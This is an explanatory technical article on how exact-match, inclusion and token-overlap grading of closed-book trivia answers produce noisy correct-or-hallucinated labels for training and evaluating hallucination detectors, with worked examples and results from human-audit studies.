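# Exact-match grading of closed-book question answering as a source of labels for hallucination detection

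## What hallucination detectors are and why they need labelled answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores how likely each of a model's answers is to be a hallucination. It has to work without the correct answer, because a user who already had that answer would not need the detector.

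The people who build and test detectors do need correct answers. They cannot tell whether a detector's scores separate right outputs from wrong ones until thousands of model outputs have been labelled right or wrong. The easiest way to get these labels is closed-book question answering. A researcher asks a model trivia questions without supplying any documents, so the model answers from what it has stored in its parameters. A short program then compares the text of each output with the dataset's reference answer, and labels a match as right and a mismatch as a hallucination. The strictest form of this comparison, exact match, requires the whole output to equal the reference after the program has removed differences in capitals, punctuation and the like.

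Whether such labels deserve the trust that detector research puts in them depends, to begin with, on what they are supposed to measure.

### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" has no agreed definition. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) cites a survey that found 31 distinct frameworks for it. Three uses of the word matter here.

The broadest definition of hallucination includes any error a model makes. Orgad and colleagues use this definition, counting factual mistakes, biases and failures of common sense.

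In an older use, from tasks such as summarisation where the model works from a text, a hallucination is content that the text does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the meaning spread to factual error in general, and quotes a much-cited survey that still defines hallucination as content "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, explicitly distinguishes faithfulness in this sense from truth. For example, a summary that repeats a wrong date from its source is faithful, but silently correcting the date would make it unfaithful.

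In the narrowest sense, a model hallucinates when it lacks a fact and invents a plausible, more or less arbitrary answer. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used the word this way in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, writing that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". By this definition, a model that has learned a popular misconception and repeats it every time is wrong but not hallucinating. Some researchers prefer "confabulation" for invented content, but researchers also define that word differently. *ReFACT* applies it to plausible text with subtle inaccuracies, while Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for confident errors that persist however the question is reworded. Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as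 a confident or plausible error.

A string comparison cannot distinguish these uses because it only detects whether an answer differs from a reference. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) gives the example of a question about who runs Apple, for which the dataset stores "Timothy Donald Cook". The correct answer "Tim Cook" fails the comparison, as does the wrong answer "Tim Apple". A mismatch also does not show whether a wrong answer was a guess, a misconception or an outdated fact.

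### How detectors work

Detectors differ mainly in how much access to the model they require.

Some detectors use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A simple detector reduces the probabilities of the tokens in the answer to one number, such as the average log-probability, (1/N) Σ log p(token) over the N tokens, or the single lowest value. A low number makes the answer suspect. Some commercial interfaces expose these probabilities, so the method also works on models whose internals are not public. However, the probabilities also depend on the choice of wording. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, point out that a model can assign the same probabilities to "big" and "small" as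 to "big" and "huge", although only the first pair disagrees on the facts. Their detector, GURI, therefore uses the identities of the candidate tokens as well as their probabilities. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score.

Other detectors sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness, and measure how much the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT compares a response with further sampled passages and looks for statements that the samples do not support. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. Ten samples that all mean the same thing give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. These methods need only the generated text, but they require several generations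 per question. They work best for hallucination in the narrow sense, because arbitrary inventions tend to vary from one sample to the next, but they miss errors that the model repeats every time.

The third approach uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list and predicts whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues used logistic regression, a very simple classifier, and found that it predicted correctness best at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Probes require full access to the model. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task carries over only to tasks that require similar skills, so probes need many labelled answers to learn from.

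### The labelling pipeline

Orgad and colleagues formalise the usual procedure, which starts with a dataset of questions q and reference answers y. The model generates an answer ŷ to each question, and ŷ is compared with y. The label z is 1 if the generated answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The result is a list of triples (q, ŷ, z).

The triples are specific to the model that wrote the answers. Because two models go wrong on different questions, *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) builds a separate labelled dataset for each generating model. Orgad and colleagues planned for 10,000 training and 10,000 test answers per dataset, size permitting, and studied four models, which makes up to 80,000 answers for one large dataset. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection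 Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers for an audit of automatic graders. Most groups cannot label answers by hand at the larger scale. Automatic labels are so common more for this reason than because researchers trust string comparison.

Researchers use labels in both training and testing. Training adjusts the weights of a probe or other learned detector until its predictions fit z. In testing, the researcher compares the detector's scores on new answers with the z values of those answers. The detector never receives the reference. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) stresses that its references are used only offline, to construct labels, and that the detector receives only the question and the answer at test time.

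Sampling methods and simple probability scores need no training, but they sometimes still rely on labelled answers. For their simplest baseline, Goldshtein and colleagues tried the mean, minimum and maximum of the token probabilities and kept whichever did best on a labelled validation set. When the same grader supplies the labels for training and evaluation, a systematic mistake in its grading affects both what the detector learns and how the researcher judges the result.

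### TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA

Three question sets recur in this research: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. All three came with documents, which closed-book studies leave out. Readers therefore cannot tell from a dataset's name whether a test was closed-book. Goldshtein and colleagues, for example, ran TriviaQA and HotpotQA closed-book but supplied passages with Natural Questions.

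*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For such answers, the dataset also accepts Wikipedia's aliases (alternative names for the same thing), while numerical and free-form answers have a single accepted string. Si and colleagues report an average of about 14 accepted answers per question with aliases and one without, so grading depends heavily on whether a researcher's script loads the alias list. *CHORD* (2026), a detector paper, uses the list whenever it exists and the single main answer otherwise.

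*Natural Questions* (2019) uses real queries to Google's search engine. An annotator received each query with a Wikipedia page and marked a short answer if the page contained one. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, created NQ-Open from this dataset by discarding the pages and any answers longer than five tokens, which left 79,168 training, 8,757 development and 3,610 test questions. Si and colleagues count 1.74 reference answers per test question. Some questions have several references because annotators highlighted different text, such as "Lenin" and "Chairman Lenin", but no one tried to list every name for a person. The original training questions had one annotator each, while those now in the test set had five, so a detector's training answers may be graded against fewer references than its test answers.

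HotpotQA has the fewest accepted answers per question. For *HotpotQA* (2018), Yang, Qi and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that draw on both, such as which band a late member of Mother Love Bone had previously belonged to. The set has 112,779 questions. As *QAScore* (2022) notes, each has one correct answer, which is either a stretch of text from the paragraphs or a yes or no, and there are no aliases. One example answer that Yang and colleagues list is "10th or even 13th century", a phrase that a model is unlikely to produce without seeing the paragraph.

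### Scoring a detector

Once the test answers have labels, most papers sum up a detector's performance in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model answers six questions and gets three wrong. A detector gives the wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes nine pairs. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three right answers, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than the right answers at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.6, which gives two more. The detector's AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied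 pair would count as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would not change it. The labels alone determine which answers count as wrong and which as right.

Real detectors score lower. On closed-book TriviaQA with three open-weight models, Goldshtein and colleagues report 0.55 to 0.67 for simple probability summaries, 0.74 to 0.78 for LOS-Net, a learned detector that uses probabilities alone, and 0.76 to 0.82 for GURI. On the same dataset with Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues report 0.60 for averaged raw token scores, 0.66 for P(True), 0.71 for a probe on the last token, and 0.85 for a probe on the answer tokens. Some of these gaps are wide, but GURI led LOS-Net on TriviaQA by as little as 0.02 for one open-weight model and trailed it by 0.007 on the closed model GPT-4.1. When detectors score this close together, even a slightly wrong labelling rule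 can affect the comparison.

### Where exact match came from

Exact match was originally designed for reading comprehension. In *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the answer to every question is a segment of a given Wikipedia passage. Crowd workers highlighted the segment, and a system had to pick out the same one. Comparing strings is reasonable in this setting because the workers and the system both copy from the same text. But when Rajpurkar and colleagues graded one person's answers against those of the others, exact match was only 77.0%. Most mismatches arose because one person included inessential words that another left out, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

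Researchers later converted reading tests into open-domain ones, where a system must find its own evidence, but kept exact-match scoring. Lee and colleagues graded NQ-Open by exact match with any reference string. *Towards Robust Evaluation*, a survey by Srivastava and Memon (2024), lists exact match as a metric for six of ten short-answer datasets. When the tests were converted, systems still mostly copied their answers from retrieved documents, so the assumption behind the metric weakened but still held.

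Roberts and colleagues, who named closed-book question answering, fine-tuned the language model T5 to answer questions without a text to copy from. They noted that exact match relies on answers being extracted from a text, while their model generated its answers freely. They reviewed 150 Natural Questions answers that exact match had marked wrong and judged only 62% of them to be truly wrong.

More recent evidence supports this. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) restricted models to a fixed list of answer names, and the word-overlap score of Llama-3.2-3B on one question set rose by 7.4% with no change to the model. Part of that gain may come from having fewer candidate answers rather than from better-matched wording, so it is an upper estimate of the effect of phrasing alone.

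T5 was trained on each dataset's own question-answer pairs, which taught it to reply in a few words. Detector studies often use chat models without that training, and Orgad and colleagues did not limit the length of their models' answers, to mimic ordinary use. When asked for the capital of Connecticut, such a model returns a full sentence naming Hartford. Strict exact match labels that sentence a hallucination because the reference answer is the single word "Hartford".

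## Turning a generated answer into a label

The matching rule that rejects the Hartford sentence is the last of several choices that determine a label. The researcher first writes a prompt and sets how the model selects each word and when it stops. A script may then extract the answer from the surrounding text. It normalises what is left, compares it with every accepted reference, and stores a 1 or a 0. A different choice at any of these steps can flip the label, even though the model has not changed.

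### Prompting, decoding and stopping

The prompt largely determines the length of the output. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, Goldshtein and colleagues give the model only the question. With this prompt, a chat model asked what year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA from his first retirement is likely to reply with a full sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", although the reference answer is just "1995".

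Researchers can ask models for bare answers. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models give the shortest direct answer on DROP, a reading test that supplies a passage with each question. On TriviaQA, the model chose between the reference answer and a wrong answer prepared in advance, instead of generating free text.

A few-shot prompt puts a few solved questions, each with an answer of a word or two, before the real question so that the model copies the short format. This works even with a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. However, a base model also tends to continue the pattern after its answer by starting a new line and writing another question. The script has to cut the output at the first line break, or it will grade the extra text as part of the answer.

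Short answers are easier to grade, but a detector built on two-word answers may later have to score chatbot replies of several sentences.

The next choice is decoding, the way the model picks each token. Goldshtein and colleagues, Tong and colleagues, and Roy, Misra and colleagues, in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), use greedy decoding. The model always takes the most probable token, so each question has one answer and one label. Other researchers sample. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) samples five answers per question with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.5), using one to train the detector and all five for validation and testing. The same question can then have some answers labelled right and others wrong.

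Sampling several answers per question also affects what an AUROC means. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that a detector can score well on an AUROC pooled over all answers by recognising hard questions, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The paper therefore adds a second AUROC that compares only answers to the same question. A detector that gives all of a question's answers the same score gets 0.5 on this second measure, however high its pooled AUROC is.

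Detectors that measure agreement between samples give one score to a whole set of answers. The label can come from one greedy answer or from the majority of the samples. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares the two options with 20 samples per question. In that experiment, majority labels gave every method a slightly higher AUROC, but each proposed method still beat the version it was meant to improve.

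Generation ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a cap on length. If the cap is too low, a wordy model is cut off before it gets to the answer. The Jordan sentence would no longer contain "1995" if it were cut off one word early. If the cap is high and the model rambles, the answer makes up less of the text, and the reference is more likely to appear somewhere in it by accident. Goldshtein and colleagues capped their open-weight models at 100 tokens and didn't let them stop at the end marker, so every answer ran to exactly 100 tokens and the script also graded whatever followed the real answer. They capped GPT-4.1 at 50 tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* also caps answers at 100 tokens, but its answers average between 6 and 35.

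Some scripts then extract the answer from the output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Tong and colleagues let the model write out a full solution and compared only the final number. Trivia answers have no fixed position in the output, so a script either searches all of it or uses a second language model to pick out the answer.

### Normalisation

Normalisation removes differences in form that no human grader would count as mistakes. The common version, which comes from reading-comprehension tests, has four steps:

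```
normalise(s):
    convert s to lower case
    delete punctuation
    delete the words "a", "an" and "the"
    reduce each run of spaces to one space and trim the ends
```

"The Beatles." and "beatles" become identical. "Two" and "2" do not, and neither do "Beyoncé" and "Beyonce".

These steps occasionally delete something that matters. Removing punctuation turns "3.5" into "35". Removing articles turns "Vitamin A" into "vitamin", which also occurs in "Vitamin C", and turns the band name "The The" into an empty string. Most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every text, so a script that searches the output for this reference would accept any answer.

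Scripts also differ in how they handle punctuation. If a script deletes hyphens, "Jay-Z" becomes "jayz" and no longer matches "Jay Z". Replacing punctuation with a space fixes this, but it turns "1,000" into "1 000", which doesn't match "1000".

Roy and colleagues convert text to lower case, remove punctuation and strip articles. Goldshtein and colleagues only convert to lower case. They can do less because they look for the reference answer anywhere in the output, so a full stop after the answer doesn't prevent a match. Punctuation inside a name can still prevent one, because "JRR Tolkien" does not contain "J.R.R. Tolkien".

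### The matching rules

As before, ŷ is the model's output and z its label, 1 for right and 0 for hallucinated. Let Y be the set of accepted references for the question and N the normalisation above. Three kinds of rule cover most string-based grading:

```
Strict exact match:  z = 1 if N(ŷ) equals N(y) for some y in Y
Inclusion match:     z = 1 if N(ŷ) contains N(y) for some y in Y
Overlap threshold:   z = 1 if overlap(N(ŷ), N(y)) ≥ t for some y in Y
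```

Otherwise, z = 0. Inclusion match compares characters, so a short reference can match inside a longer word unless the script checks for word boundaries.

The usual measure of overlap is token F1. "Token" here means a word between spaces, not the word pieces that a language model works with. Suppose the output has m words, the reference has n, and they share c words, with repeated words counted as often as they occur in both. Precision is the share of the output's words that are in the reference, P = c/m. Recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the output, R = c/n. F1 is their harmonic mean:

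F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2c / (m + n)

ROUGE-L, a measure first used to grade summaries, takes word order into account. It replaces c with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Cook, Tim" and "Tim Cook" have a token F1 of 1, but their longest common subsequence is one word, so their ROUGE-L is 0.5. Most papers use the F1 form of ROUGE-L, but some use only its recall.

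All three rules, as written above, accept an answer that matches any one reference, which is the purpose of aliases. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* instead averages ROUGE-L over the references and requires a mean of at least 0.7. If the references are "New York City", "NYC" and "Big Apple", and the model answers "NYC", the scores are 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.33, so the answer fails despite matching a reference exactly. Adding an alias can therefore make a question harder to get right. The paper partly compensates by also accepting an answer if BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar two texts are in meaning, scores it above 0.5 against any single reference.

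The number of reference answers may also affect how many answers are labelled right. Goldshtein and colleagues used an inclusion match that accepted any alias, and it labelled 58% to 61% of their open-weight models' TriviaQA answers right. On HotpotQA, which has no aliases, it labelled 25% to 34% right. HotpotQA questions are also harder, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the missing aliases.

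Finally, the script stores the label, but the convention varies between papers. Goldshtein and colleagues use 1 for a factual answer, while *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* uses 1 for a hallucination. Reusing a label file with the wrong convention turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

### One question under every rule

The rules disagree on the Jordan sentence. After normalisation it is "michael jordan returned to nba in 1995", which has seven words. Strict exact match fails because the sentence is not equal to the reference, "1995", but inclusion match succeeds because the sentence contains it. For token F1, the two share one word, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/(7 + 1) = 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.3, the script gives this right answer a false hallucination label. A script that keeps "the" gets an F1 of 2/9, or 0.22.

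Suppose the model answers "In 1993, not 1995". This is wrong, since 1993 is the year Jordan retired, and strict exact match marks it as wrong. Inclusion match marks it as correct because it contains the reference, 1995, even though the answer rules that year out. The output has four words and shares one with the reference, so F1 is 2/(4 + 1) = 0.40, and a cut-off of 0.3 also wrongly marks the answer as correct.

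| Output | In fact | Strict exact match | Inclusion match | Token F1 | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | right | right | right | 1.00 | right | right |
| In 1995 | right | hallucinated | right | 0.67 | right | right |
| Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | right | hallucinated | right | 0.25 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| In 1993, not 1995 | wrong | hallucinated | right | 0.40 | right | hallucinated |

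None of the rules labels all four outputs correctly. No cut-off would fix this, because the wrong answer scores higher than the full correct sentence. ROUGE-L gives the same scores as token F1 here because each output shares only one word with the reference.

### What a cut-off means

The formula for F1 shows what a cut-off does to right answers. If the output contains the whole reference, then c = n and F1 = 2n/(m + n). This reaches a cut-off t only if

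m ≤ n(2 − t)/t

An overlap threshold in effect limits how long a right answer can be and still be marked correct. With a one-word reference such as "1995", the answer can have at most five words at a cut-off of 0.3, three at 0.5, and one at 0.7. With a two-word reference such as "Tim Cook", the limits are eleven, six and three. A 25-word answer, roughly 35 model tokens, would score below 0.1 against a one-word reference. The same cut-off may therefore suit few-shot answers and reject nearly every right answer from a chat model, so it matters a lot whether the prompt elicits short answers.

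F1 also takes only a few values when texts are this short, so scores often equal the cut-off. "It was 1995" scores exactly 0.5 against "1995", which counts as right if the rule is "at least 0.5" and wrong if it is "more than 0.5". This difference is easy to miss in a methods section.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested cut-offs against human judgements of 450 model outputs. For the F1 form of ROUGE-L, the cut-off that matched human judgement best varied from task to task and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen cut-off could give nearly every output the same label. ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1 came closest to the human labels among the word-overlap rules. It requires every word of the reference to appear in the output in the right order. Because recall ignores the length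 of the output, this rule accepts the full Jordan sentence. It also accepts "In 1993, not 1995", and Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit it by listing several answers.

A researcher who has human labels can fit the cut-off to them. Valjakka and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 for each model. They report the best agreement with their annotators on the full set as an optimistic upper bound. For a fairer estimate, they chose the cut-off on two-thirds of the answers and applied it to the remaining third. Most detector papers have no such labels and use a round number from earlier work.

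### Rules in published detectors

Detector papers from 2024 mostly graded answers by word overlap. According to Valjakka and colleagues, INSIDE, which measures how much a model's internal representations vary across sampled answers, counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L exceeded 0.5. It also reported results with a separate rule based on the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Yin and colleagues required a ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 for their detector, so "It was 1995", which scores exactly 0.5, would be right under their rule but wrong under INSIDE's. They also checked their results with a cut-off of 0.3.

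Secondary accounts of these rules sometimes disagree. For the semantic density detector of Qiu and Miikkulainen, Valjakka and colleagues report a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3, while Santilli and colleagues list a range from 0.1 to 1.0. Both could be accurate if 0.3 was the main setting and the range was a robustness check. For the 2024 paper on semantic entropy, Santilli and colleagues list both a token F1 cut-off of 0.3 and an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade the answer.

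Papers from 2026 use a wider mix of grading methods, and several have replaced string rules with judges on at least some datasets. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) use a judge for three of their question sets. For the fourth, SQuAD, they use a token F1 cut-off of 0.5, which they describe as a proxy for that dataset and not a general definition of hallucination. *DeMTS* (2026), a detector for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes, also takes its labels from a judge.

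| Paper | Questions | How the model answers | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldshtein and colleagues | TriviaQA and HotpotQA, closed-book; Natural Questions with passages | Question-only prompt when closed-book; greedy; 100 tokens (GPT-4.1: up to 50) | Inclusion match, lower case only |
| Roy and colleagues | 500 TriviaQA questions | Greedy | "Exact match" after normalisation |
| Tong and colleagues | DROP, with passages | Greedy; shortest direct answer | Exact match after normalisation |
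| *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* | TriviaQA without documents, NQ-Open and two others | Several answers per question | Mean ROUGE-L of at least 0.7, or BLEURT above 0.5 for one reference |
| Yao and colleagues | SQuAD | One answer per question | Token F1 above 0.5 |
| Yao and colleagues | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ | One answer per question | LLM judge (DeepSeek-V3) |
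| *DeMTS* | TriviaQA, HotpotQA | Diffusion language models | LLM judge (Qwen3-8B) |
| *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions, BioASQ | Five answers at temperature 0.5; up to 100 tokens | LLM judge (GPT-5 mini) |

A paper can report "exact match" without making clear which rule produced the labels. Roy and colleagues list their normalisation steps but do not specify whether the whole output has to equal the reference. Six of their seven models are base models, which rarely stop on their own after a bare answer. One of these, Pythia-6.9B, gets 43.8% of the questions right. Under strict exact match, that would be possible only if the prompt or the script had trimmed its output to the answer alone, so the rule may in practice have been inclusion match.

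Tong and colleagues use the word "exact" for two different tests. Their DROP labels come from comparing a deliberately short answer with the reference. In a separate experiment on how often a model mentions certain keywords, they count an "exact hit" when the keyword appears anywhere in the generated text, which is an inclusion test. In *DeMTS*, the "Exact Match Rule" in the judge's prompt is an instruction to accept an output that any one of the references supports, and it involves no string comparison. In *DECK*, a study of which detectors miss which kinds of error, Chauhan (2026) uses the name "Exact Match" for a detector that checks whether a model's sampled answers agree with one another, not with the reference.

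If the grading script is public, running it on the Jordan sentence with the reference "1995" is a quick way to find out how it matches answers. Strict exact match rejects the sentence, as does token F1 or ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.3 or higher, while inclusion match accepts it.

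## Right answers marked as hallucinations

The Jordan sentence comes from a study of right answers that string matching rejects. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked by hand the answers that 12 question-answering systems gave to 301 questions from NQ-Open. One of the systems, OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, got 12.6% of the questions right by strict exact match and 71.4% by human judgement.

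InstructGPT is long obsolete, so these percentages are not estimates for current models. The reasons for the mismatches remain more relevant, because most of them lie in the questions, the reference answers and the matching rule.

### Twelve systems graded by people

Ten of the 12 systems searched Wikipedia and answered from the passages they found. For the other two, Kamalloo and colleagues ran InstructGPT closed-book, both zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt, and few-shot, with 64 question-answer pairs from the NQ-Open training data. Together, the 12 systems produced 1,490 distinct answers.

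Two of the authors judged every answer, using a search engine when needed. They did not know which system had written an answer or whether it was one of the dataset's reference answers. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly to questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date, and a third person broke the ties. Kamalloo and colleagues then added the accepted answers to the reference answers and rescored the systems.

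| System | Setting | Exact match | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | closed-book | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | closed-book | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | copies its answer from a passage | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| R2-D2 | copies or writes its answer from passages | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| EMDR² | writes its answer from passages | 53.2% | 73.1% |

Across all 12 systems, scores were on average 24 points higher under human judgement than under exact match. DPR, which copies its answers from text as exact match assumes, gained the least. EMDR² ranked first under exact match, but few-shot InstructGPT overtook it under human judgement. The same InstructGPT model was tested with and without solved examples, and its two scores differ by 21 points under exact match but only 4 under human judgement, so the examples mostly taught it the expected format.

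Exact match would have labelled 87.4% of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers as hallucinations, but people rejected only 28.6% of the answers, so about two-thirds of the hallucination labels would have been false. The share is 63% for few-shot InstructGPT and 24% for DPR.

The share of rejected answers that were right was lower for T5, which had learned to reply in a few words. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of its rejected answers. Of these, 20 differed from a reference only in phrasing, 20 were right answers that the annotators had not listed, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article behind them. After dropping the unanswerable questions and counting the 40 right answers as correct, they estimated an accuracy of 57.8%, compared with their best exact-match score of 35.2% on the open-domain version of Natural Questions.

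The EfficientQA competition of 2020 gives a third estimate, for systems that mostly retrieved passages. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) had three people rate each answer from eight systems as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. The questions came from the same source as Natural Questions and had up to five references each. Microsoft's entry scored 54.0% by exact match, 65.8% counting only definitely correct answers, and 78.1% counting possibly correct ones too. Among systems under 500 MiB, a joint entry from University College London and Facebook beat one from the Korean company Naver by exact match, 33.4% to 32.1%, but the raters put Naver ahead, 42.2% to 39.4%.

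### The same answer in different words

In the NQ-Open study, people accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as a reference answer but used different words.

Names account for 9.3% of the 493. A person's name may be written with initials, a nickname or several middle names, as with "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". When Roberts and colleagues' model had to name the actress who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, it answered "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew", which exact match rejected because the reference was "Kate Mulgrew". Names of organisations vary too. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which trains probes on models' forecasts, cites "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and "F.B.I." as a reason not to grade by string. Normalisation makes "the FBI" and "F.B.I." identical, but it doesn't match either to the full name.

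Synonyms are harder to list in advance than names, because there is no Wikipedia page to collect them from. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) examined 102 right answers that exact match had rejected on ROPES, a reading test that supplies passages. The mismatched pairs included "12 PM" and "12 noon", and "wetlands area" and "wetland".

A further 10.1% of the 493 answers contained a reference answer word for word inside an explanation, as the Jordan sentence does. Another 11.4% added or dropped a word or two, such as "in the Gospel of Luke" instead of "Gospel of Luke", or "citizens" instead of "ordinary citizens".

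Whether a longer answer is right also depends on whether its extra claims count. Suppose a model gives the right year for Jordan's return but names the wrong team. When Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the long answers by cause, they looked only at the part that answered the question, so this one would count as right. Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators to mark an answer as hallucinated if any specific claim in it was false. By that standard, exact match would be correct to label this answer a hallucination, though for the wrong reason. Both standards would accept a right answer with a true addition, but exact match rejects that too.

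Exact match can reject correct numerical answers because of units or rounding. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, a study of reading tests with passages supplied, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models added "years" or a percent sign where the reference was a bare number, as in "93.5%" for "93.5". A normaliser that deletes all punctuation would have accepted "93.5%", so this failure depends on the normaliser. Dates can also differ in form, as with "April 15" and "April 15th". No normaliser can judge whether an approximate value is close enough. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted "3.97 degrees" for "about 3.99 degrees", whereas the rules that Li and colleagues adapted from trivia contests require exact figures unless the question asks for an estimate.

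### Coarser and finer answers

In 15.0% of the 493 mismatches, the answer is also right but is more or less specific than the reference. For example, "1960" and "July 4, 1960" are both correct answers to when the 50th star was added to the United States flag, and "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" are both correct answers to where the Citrus Bowl is played.

An answer more specific than the reference is usually safe to accept, since "July 4, 1960" implies "1960". Whether a less specific answer is acceptable depends on the question. When an EfficientQA question asked where the industrial revolution in the United States began, the reference was "in Pawtucket" and the raters accepted "Rhode Island", the state that Pawtucket is in. Under Li and colleagues' rules, "Europe" is a wrong answer to where the Eiffel Tower is if the reference is "France". A person who applies such rules strictly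 will find fewer false hallucination labels than one who accepts any true statement, which may explain part of the difference between published error rates.

### Questions with several right answers

List questions make up 20.6% of the 493 mismatches. A question about strict nature reserves in the Philippines has six references in NQ-Open, but there are more than six reserves. Other questions ask for any example of a kind. The United States Postal Service is a good example of a government monopoly, but the annotators had not thought of it. Compound questions add a formatting problem, because "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" does not match "between 1881 and 1885". *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of list questions, grades each item separately with an LLM judge. The judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model, more often than a ROUGE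 cut-off did.

Ambiguous questions have several right answers because they have several meanings. In the EfficientQA data, someone asked for the "gold woman in guardians of the galaxy 2". The reference answer is the character, Ayesha, but a system gave the actress, Elizabeth Debicki. Such questions are common in Natural Questions because people typed the dataset's questions into a search box for their own use.

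People also disagree on these labels. Min and colleagues describe a question about who has the most Super Bowl rings, which could mean a player, a team, or anyone including coaches. For the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers", one rater chose definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. For 51.5% of the EfficientQA questions, the original annotators agreed enough and no rater called the question ambiguous. On these questions, counting possibly correct answers as correct raised the score of Microsoft's system by 3 points, compared with 12 points on the full set. For many of the remaining questions, no grader could produce a label that everyone would accept.

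A chat model may respond to an ambiguous question by asking which person or thing the user means. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) treats such replies as a labelling problem, because its fuzzy string matching marks them incorrect although they contain no factual error. These replies made up at most 1.35% of the sampled TriviaQA answers from three small models. PopQA questions are more likely to prompt them, because they ask about obscure people and things that often share a name.

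Some questions are ambiguous only because they don't specify a date. "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" had one answer in February 2018 and another in May. Roberts and colleagues' model named James Brokenshire as secretary of state for Northern Ireland, while the reference answer was Karen Bradley. Both have held the office, but a detector that correctly rates Brokenshire as a remembered fact is marked wrong.

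### Wrong and outdated references

Some reference answers are wrong. NQ-Open gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the right answer is "Mestizos". Kamalloo and colleagues attributed 14% of the mismatches in their study to wrong reference answers or ambiguous questions.

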